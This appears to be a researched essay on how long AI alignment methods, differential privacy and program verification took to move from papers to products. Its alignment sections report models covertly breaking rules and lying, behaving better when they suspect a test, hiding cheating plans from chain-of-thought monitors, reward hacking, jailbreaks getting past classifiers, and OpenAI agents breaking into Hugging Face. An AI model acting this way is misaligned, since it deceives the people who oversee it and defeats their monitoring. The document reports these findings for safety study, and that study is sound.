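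In the more striking demonstration, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in score, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They also found that feedback had to continue as the behavior changed. When they collected it all at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

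Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one task, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After it was trained on 5,000 judgments, in which people picked the best of four continuations, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

Summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 judgments, the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier," which lifted whole sentences from the text and skipped the preamble. Hired labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, labelers agreed with the researchers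 only 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a problem of managing people as much as training networks. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement throughout. When choosing between two options, labelers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

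The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using them to the post author's own summary 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but after correcting for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the author's summary about 65 percent of the time. This is the best candidate for RLHF's working form, because summarizing real posts is a realistic task and OpenAI's later models used the same training method.

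### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the requests OpenAI's customers were making. About 46 percent of these were for writing of some kind, and only 4 percent were for summaries. Forty contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT.

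Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

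These results combine the effects of the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning, so they overstate what the human comparisons added. The judges also came from the same small group that had supplied the training data. To check whether this biased the results, the researchers hired labelers who had produced none of the data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The experiment did not test whether a wider public would agree.

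### The default model and ChatGPT

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models were the default for programmers using its service. The company described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. An earlier version had been available for testing since January 2021, but it had learned only from demonstrations.

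A footnote to the January 2022 announcement casts doubt on treating it as the first deployment. According to the footnote, the models on sale used the same human feedback data as the ones in the paper but a "slightly different training method." Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the method behind that year's second version, text-davinci-002. The model was trained to imitate human demonstrations and the answers of its own that people had rated highly. OpenAI later listed the first version as trained the same way. Human judgments served to select examples for these models to copy, without reinforcement learning.

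According to Scale, which supplied the feedback, the first model in the series to use full RLHF was text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022. ChatGPT followed two days later. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods as InstructGPT, with changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI attributed some of ChatGPT's wordiness to trainers who preferred longer answers, the same bias that Stiennon and colleagues had corrected for.

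The lags below are in years. The choice between January and November 2022 doesn't affect them at this precision.

| Starting point | Microsoft's web search (2005) | OpenAI's language models (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry formula, 1952 | 53 | 70 |
| Learning to rank from clicks, 2002 | 3 | 20 |
| TAMER, 2008 | not used | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences, 2011 | not used | 11 |
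| Robots and Atari games, 2017 | not used | 5 |
| Summaries, 2020 | not used | 2 |

By the default measure, RLHF took 11 years. The 70-year figure is correct but not very informative about RLHF, because Bradley and Terry's method was for analyzing comparisons and did not involve machine learning. The five-year figure is the best measure of how long the modern method took to go from research to deployment. More exactly, it took four years and seven months to reach the default model, or five years and five months if only full RLHF counts.

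### What the method waited for

Between 2011 and 2017, learning from human preferences still needed reinforcement learning that could handle complicated tasks. Akrour's group needed hand-chosen features, whereas Christiano's team could use deep networks that learned Atari games from the screen. The price of human labor was not much of an obstacle by then. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari game cost about $25 and the human feedback, priced at the American minimum wage, about $36.

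After 2017, progress with the method was slow mostly because language models weren't yet good enough to be worth steering. Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He recalls trying a prototype on LSTM language models in mid-2017, before the transformer was released, and says it didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

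The penalty formula shows why the starting model matters. With the settings in the example, training multiplied the odds of the better answer by 7.4. This is a large change for an answer the model already gives one time in ten, but an answer with odds of one in a million would remain almost impossible. Human feedback works mainly by making a model do more often what it can already do. OpenAI similarly described InstructGPT as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts, and said the extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing and data of the original training. Leike said in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* that text-davinci-003 got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally more capable."

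Size can't fully explain the wait, though. The small InstructGPT that beat GPT-3 had fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2 of 2019. Part of the wait was for data, because OpenAI lacked realistic requests to train on until it had customers. Programmers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 because it handled them badly, so labelers had to write the first prompts themselves. Users of the January 2021 test version then supplied the requests used to train the 2022 models.

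### Better products and safer ones

Christiano and colleagues had worried about machines that pursue the wrong goals, and Stiennon and colleagues also gave long-term safety as a motive. But RLHF probably spread so fast because it made models more useful. The InstructGPT results support this reading, since the model improved greatly at following instructions but unevenly on safety. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of bias. OpenAI also warned that models that follow instructions better may be easier to misuse.

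The first InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, a drop in performance that researchers call an "alignment tax." OpenAI noted that developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about. Its researchers eliminated most of the drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning.

How much commercial value RLHF added is harder to say. A critic commenting on Christiano's essay argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit, or blame, for the investment boom that followed. Christiano replied that imitating good conversations would have worked almost as well, and that the chat format and easy access mattered more. He also thought that without his team, others at OpenAI would have tried RLHF or something equally good.

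The releases of November 2022 support Christiano on the first point. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT came out two days apart, both trained with full RLHF, but only ChatGPT, which was free and had a chat window, became a mass-market product. In Scale's tests, moving from imitation to RLHF also improved results, with exceptions. When sorting 250 restaurant and shop reviews by sentiment without examples, text-davinci-003 was over 30 percent more accurate than its predecessor. With four examples in the prompt, it was slightly less accurate, at 87 percent compared with its predecessor's 92. Its answers were also about 65 percent longer. But Christiano was judging the side effects of his own work, and ChatGPT had extra training on dialogue, so free access and the chat window may not fully explain its success.

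Other developers soon adopted the method, and by 2023 it was part of the training of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Researchers still use it in 2026, though developers have added methods that need fewer human labels or no separate reward model. *RENEW* (July 2026) still defines RLHF by the Bradley–Terry formula, but it uses people's comparisons to correct a world model's predictions rather than to teach it what people want. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to a robot's or program's actions.

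## Alignment methods after RLHF, from paper to product

RLHF needs tens of thousands of human comparisons, a separate reward model and a stage of reinforcement learning that is hard to run well. From late 2022, researchers published ways to replace individual parts of this process, as well as safeguards that run outside the model and block dangerous requests and answers. Developers adopted several of these methods within months, though the only public evidence is usually the developer's own statement. Other alignment methods, some of them older, are not known to be used in any product.

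### Constitutional AI and Claude

In December 2022, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a method that replaces human judgments about harm with written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) calls the list of principles a constitution and uses about ten.

In the first of two training stages, researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it a request meant to draw out a harmful answer. In one example, someone wants to break into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to criticize its answer and rewrite it, and the new answer explains that hacking the network would invade the neighbor's privacy. They can repeat this process with a different principle each time. They then train a fresh copy of the model to imitate the rewritten answers.

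The second stage is RLHF, except that a model rather than a person chooses which of two answers better fits a principle. The reward model learns from those choices. People still made about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and the model made about 183,000 for harmlessness.

The method works only if a model can recognize the better of two answers. The best models chose correctly well over 90 percent of the time on 221 test comparisons from earlier work, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harm. But they had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the crowdworkers who supplied the older labels had often rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better definition of a good answer.

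Claude came out in March 2023, according to Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* confirmed that the released model used an updated version of the paper's principles. The lag was at most three months, because a few partner companies had tried Claude before March. Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution, and in January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind the rules.

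### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps RLHF's human comparisons but removes its reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford published it in May 2023.

DPO starts from the penalty formula used in RLHF, with π for the current model's probability of an answer, ρ for the original model's and β for the strength of the penalty. For any reward r, the best possible model multiplies each ρ by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for r gives

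r = β × log(π / ρ) + c,

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The reward can therefore be calculated from the language model's own probabilities, without a second network. In a comparison of two answers, c cancels out. Putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted chance that people prefer A to B:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(π_A / ρ_A) − log(π_B / ρ_B)])).

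If people preferred A, the loss is −log P, and training changes the model's weights to reduce that loss. The table shows the effect for the earlier RLHF example, in which the original model answers A 10 percent of the time and β is 0.5.

| How often the model now answers A | P | Loss when people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 45% | 0.73 | 0.31 |

If people choose A in 73 percent of comparisons, DPO's average loss is lowest when the model answers A 45 percent of the time. RLHF produced the same share when A's score was one point higher, a gap that corresponds to people choosing A 73 percent of the time. In theory the two methods have the same goal, but DPO reaches it with ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons.

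Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for standard reinforcement learning. The largest models tested had about six billion parameters, so the paper could not show that DPO would work for the biggest chatbots.

The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct on 11 December 2023 and said it had trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). It also offered the model through its own online service, a little over six months after the DPO paper appeared. DPO reached wide use within 11 months of the paper, when Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and used it to power the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta combined DPO with conventional reinforcement learning and other methods, and outsiders can't tell how much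 DPO contributed. Both companies adopted a method invented elsewhere, whereas Anthropic had developed constitutional AI for its own use.

### Deliberative alignment and OpenAI's o-series

In late 2024 OpenAI began selling reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Deliberative alignment teaches such a model the text of its safety rules, which the model then works through in its chain of thought when a request is doubtful. Constitutional AI instead uses its principles to produce training data, and the finished model need not refer to them.

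In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a two-stage method for training a reasoning model to follow safety rules. They first gave the model requests and the relevant rules, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each. A second model, which also had the rules, graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so it had to recall the rules itself. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with a judge that graded the final answers. They withheld the chain of thought from this judge to avoid teaching the model to write deceptive reasoning.

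"Deliberative Alignment" appeared on 20 December 2024 and said that OpenAI had used the method on its o-series models. OpenAI had released the first full model in the series, o1, 15 days earlier, after a preview version in September. On the public record, the method therefore reached a product before the paper was published.

OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research later used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule and then lying about it. Schoen and colleagues reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 kinds of test. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be taking a test, and they found that this belief reduces covert actions. The rate in real use could therefore be higher than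 0.4 percent.

### Inoculation prompting

A model can learn more from its training data than its developers want. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in conversations that have nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," to the training examples. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. This probably works because the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

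Two research groups published inoculation prompting in October 2025. The following month, Anthropic tested it on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then begun to misbehave in other ways. Changing one line of the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable reduced the other misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, even though the models still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic said it had begun to use the technique in training Claude. By its account, the lag between publication and use was less than two months, and Anthropic may have started using the technique before it was published.

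Inoculated models can still behave badly, however. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), they behaved normally by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malicious behavior back. Even "You write secure code" brought some of it back, apparently because it resembled the training data. Inoculation is therefore better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping a user who wants the bad behavior.

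### Classifiers and probes

Other methods leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate language models trained to detect requests and answers that could help someone build a weapon. Their training starts from a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden content, which a language model uses to write large numbers of training examples in many styles and languages. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it midway.

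Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* on 31 January 2025. People had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model to answer all kinds of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. The researchers tested an improved version with 10,000 artificial attacks, which succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased computation by 23.7 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration, and within a week four people had passed all eight levels.

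Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, less than four months after the paper. By then it knew that determined attackers could sometimes get past them. A safeguard that stops most attacks can still be worth using, particularly with other defenses behind it, so its deployment doesn't show that it stops them all.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model to check requests for harm could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. An activation probe adds much less to the cost because it uses numbers, called activations, that the first model already calculates as it processes text. The probe is a small program that estimates from these numbers whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations for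 each piece of text by learned weights, adds up the results and averages the totals over the whole input.

Averaging fails on long inputs. Suppose ordinary pieces of text score −1, harmful pieces score 4, and the probe flags any input whose average is above zero. An input with ten harmful pieces in a row and five ordinary ones averages 2.3, so the probe flags it. With 990 ordinary pieces instead of five, the average falls to −0.95 and the probe misses the attack. Google's probe instead averages every ten neighboring pieces and keeps the highest average, which is 4 in both cases. The real version also learns to give some pieces more weight than others.

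In Google's tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the simple averaging probe missed 99 percent of attacks hidden in long inputs, while the new probe missed 3 percent. The new probe's overall error was 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8 percent of requests from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty in these results was large.

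The overall figures look better than the attack detection rates because they give heavy weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary requests. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, Google's chosen probe missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

"Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini" reports that this work informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. It gives no launch date, but the probes were deployed by January 2026, when the paper appeared. It traces linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, which makes the lag about nine years. But Alain and Bengio wanted to find out what the layers of a network represent, not to block dangerous requests. There was little demand for a low-compute misuse detector until language models became capable enough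 to help attackers, and the 2016 design would have failed on long inputs.

Probes are still under development. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) leaves open whether probes would work against a model that tries to evade them. It also identifies biological weapons as a subject that needs its own training data, policies and tests.

### A warning about grading written reasoning

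Some findings influence products by giving developers a reason to avoid a technique. When a reasoning model plans to cheat, it often writes the plan in its chain of thought, where a second model can detect and flag it. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model penalized during training for writing such plans learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning.

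Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. Penalizing the reasoning gives it an incentive to do so. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations repeated this concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggested that supervising a model's reasoning might still make some models safer, and it called for more research on the trade-off rather than a ban.

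OpenAI had adopted the practice before these papers. When it introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies if it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it now monitors its own agents' reasoning for misbehavior and still aims to avoid putting strong training pressure on it.

Google follows the same practice, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why by describing an accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Language about shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

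Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail on the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while mentions of shortcuts fell. If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, though anyone counting only mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

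OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, largely agreed. The reviewer said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. Together, the two companies' accidents suggest that the damage depends on what the grader penalizes and how strongly, so the 2025 warning should not be taken to mean that any grading of the reasoning ruins it.

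Following the advice has not been enough to keep reasoning easy to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) argues that monitoring works only if five conditions hold. The model must need to write its reasoning down, people must be able to read it, it must match what the model computed, the monitor must catch harmful behavior, and the reasoning must reveal something that a record of the model's actions does not. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite reporting a "substantial decrease" in its monitorability. The model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

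Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models but, after adjusting for length, no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at deliberately controlling what its reasoning shows. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more of this ability than any current model. Cheng adds that nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test did not yet exist.

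A monitor also has to be switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman point out that, according to OpenAI, its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

### Debate, amplification and formal guarantees

Debate is meant for questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and a person picks the winner. Training rewards the copy that wins. The method relies on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in May 2018 and tested it on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters, one of them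 arguing for a wrong answer, took turns revealing six pixels.

Khan and colleagues later tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read, and debate raised their accuracy from 60 to 88 percent. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debate helped less consistently when the judge lacked skill rather than information, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for.

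As of December 2026, no developer is known to use debate to train or safeguard a product. OpenAI came close in June 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code to the people who grade it, and said it was starting to bring such models into its RLHF work. But CriticGPT has no opponent, and debate is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy by having models compete.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published in October 2018, trains a model to answer hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. A person splits a question into smaller questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, and the next round uses the improved model. If every question splits into three, after four rounds one answer can stand in for 3⁴ = 81 small ones.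 The 2018 experiments covered five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a program in place of the person. Christiano had outlined the idea in blog posts by 2016, about two years before the paper.

Amplification is better counted as undeployed, though a broad definition would include constitutional AI, which reached a product in March 2023. In constitutional AI, a model uses extra computation to improve an answer and is then trained to give the improved answer directly, which is a similar cycle. But constitutional AI does not split questions into parts for a person to combine, and a person's control over each step was the main reason to expect amplified models to stay trustworthy.

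A third group of proposals relies on mathematical guarantees. One of the simplest is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks actions from a trusted source, such as a record of what people do, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source. If people cause a certain disaster once in a million actions and q is one tenth, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000 actions. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is useful only to the extent that the source is safe, and the risk adds up over many actions.

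*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a program that proves the AI system meets that definition. The guarantee would hold only as far as the model was accurate. For a general chatbot, nobody has written a model or a definition of safety that covers everything people might do with its answers.

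The table records these proposals as censored lags, alongside the methods in use. The deployment dates rest mainly on developers' own statements.

| Method | Published | Earliest known product | Lag at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | Mixtral Instruct, December 2023 | 6 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | less than zero |
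| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | less than 4 months |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude, by November 2025 | less than 2 months |
| Activation probes | 2016 | Gemini, by January 2026 | about 9 years |
| Quantilizers | 2016 | none known | more than 10 years |
| Debate | May 2018 | none known | more than 8 years |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | none known | more than 8 years |
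| Guaranteed safe AI | May 2024 | none known | more than 2 years |

"None known" does not rule out use, because a company may use a method without disclosing it. A long wait also doesn't prove that a method has failed. RLHF took 11 years to reach a product, and debate is not yet that old.

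## Differential privacy and program verification, which protect people at a cost

The ideas covered so far mostly made products better, so companies had an obvious reason to use them. Differential privacy and program verification protect people from harm, but they reduce accuracy, slow systems down or require extra labor, as do some alignment methods. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. It was in use by 2008, two years after its definition appeared. Program verification proves mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Its basic logic dates from 1969, and driverless trains in Paris relied on such proofs from 1998.

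### How differential privacy works

Exact totals can reveal individual answers. If a company reports that 12 of its 40 employees have a disability, and then 11 of 39 after Ann leaves, anyone comparing the figures can tell that Ann reported a disability.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, showed how to limit this kind of leak. Under their definition, a procedure with randomized results is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

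P(result from D is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result from D′ is in S).

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0, one person's data has no effect on the results, so the results are useless. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

Randomized response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 in a slightly different form, meets this definition. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails, so a yes doesn't prove that someone has taken drugs. Someone who has taken drugs says yes with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

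The researcher can still estimate p, the true share of drug takers, because the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5p. If 350 of the 1,000 people say yes, the estimate of p is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20 percent. The estimate's standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had told the truth, and the survey would need almost six times as many people to match that precision.

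Dwork and colleagues instead assumed a trusted organization that holds the true data and adds noise only to the published answer. The amount of noise depends on how far one person's data could change that answer. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise has an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, a published count is off by 10 on average. An error of 10 hardly matters for a city of 100,000 people but ruins the count for a block of 20.

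### Chrome, iPhones and language models

Google used randomized response in its Chrome browser. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) described a system that adds the noise on the user's computer, so Google never receives the true answer. Google could use the noisy reports to find the causes of crashes or assess new features, according to *Methods To Ensure Privacy Regarding Medical Data* (2022).

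Repeated reports can reveal a person's true answer. With new coin flips every day for a month, a person would say yes about 22 times if their true answer is yes, and about 8 times if it is no. RAPPOR therefore randomizes the answer once, stores the result, and adds further noise to the stored answer each time it sends a report.

*Learning With Differential Privacy* (2020) calls RAPPOR the first industrial implementation of differential privacy. But the US Census Bureau had used a relaxed version of the definition in 2008 for OnTheMap, a public website that shows where people live and work. OnTheMap is the better choice for the first deployment because the default measure of deployment does not require a commercial product.

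Apple followed in 2016, using differential privacy to learn which new words and emoji iPhone owners typed, and it advertised the protection to customers. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software for Mac computers and found that each item sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the total could reach 16 a day. The values of ε add up over separate releases because the ratios multiply. With a total of 16 the ratio can be as high as exp(16), almost nine million, so a company can use differential privacy and still guarantee very little.

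Training a language model with differential privacy means capping how far any one example can change the model's weights, then adding noise to each update. This makes it hard for the model to memorize one person's data, but it also makes training slower and the model less accurate. Google uses the method for small models that predict the next word on its phone keyboard. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start, and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. For large models, differential privacy remains mostly a research method, and no developer is known to have trained a leading chatbot entirely this way.

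### The 2020 census and the 2026 ban

American law requires the Census Bureau to keep responses confidential, but the bureau also publishes detailed tables for very small areas. For the 1990 to 2010 censuses, it protected people's answers partly by swapping some households' records between areas. Its researchers then reconstructed individual records by combining the published 2010 totals, and concluded that the old protections were too weak. The bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census.

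The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2021 that the test lacked a control group. In their simulation, random guessing would have produced most of the matches the bureau reported. John Abowd, who led the change as the bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues later replied with figures for people whose traits are hard to guess because they differ from most of their neighbors. In blocks where the reconstruction was perfect, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95 percent accuracy. The reply makes a convincing case that these people, who most need protection, were in danger, but it doesn't settle whether differential privacy was worth its drawbacks for everyone else.

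Early tests alarmed people who use census data, and Alabama sued to stop the method. The case was eventually dropped, and officials across the country drew voting districts from the noisy data, according to NPR's report *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Michigan Public, 2026). The bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress, and it had weakened the privacy protection in response to complaints. The final ε for data about people was 17.14, which is a very loose formal guarantee for all the redistricting tables together, although each table used only part of that total.

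On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned differential privacy. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) normally requires the bureau to protect people by "coarsening" data, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages into ranges. The bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort and may not add noise. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. It also counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the ban covers techniques much older than differential privacy.

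Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters of the ban consider coarsening more transparent and easier to understand. Critics object that coarse figures are also inaccurate for anyone who needs detail. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users warned that the bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen compare the new rules to the 1980 census standards, which the bureau has called insufficient.

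The practical effects are still uncertain. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) attributes an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the bureau's large annual survey, to the order. But Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that the bureau's leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. The bureau plans to move the survey fully to permitted methods by 2029 and to publish a trial version of its new census protections in mid-2027. A later administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

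### Hoare's rules for proving programs correct

Testing a program checks only the cases that somebody tries. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for proving that a program works for every possible input, building on a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd. The basic statement, now called a Hoare triple, has the form {P} C {Q}. If P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For a withdrawal from a bank account, one triple is

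{balance ≥ amount} balance := balance − amount {balance ≥ 0}.

The proof works backward from the desired result, a new balance of at least 0. The code replaces the balance with balance − amount, so the result holds exactly when balance − amount ≥ 0 beforehand, which is the same as the starting condition, balance ≥ amount. The proof covers every balance and withdrawal, and it shows what the rest of the program must check before running this line.

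A loop is harder to verify because it may run any number of times. The prover has to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after each pass, and no algorithm can find one for every program. Much of the work in large proofs also goes into invariants.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described what they believed was the first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel. It shows that the kernel's C code always follows a precise description of how the kernel should behave. According to the seL4 project's history, the proof was completed on 29 July 2009, 40 years after Hoare's paper.

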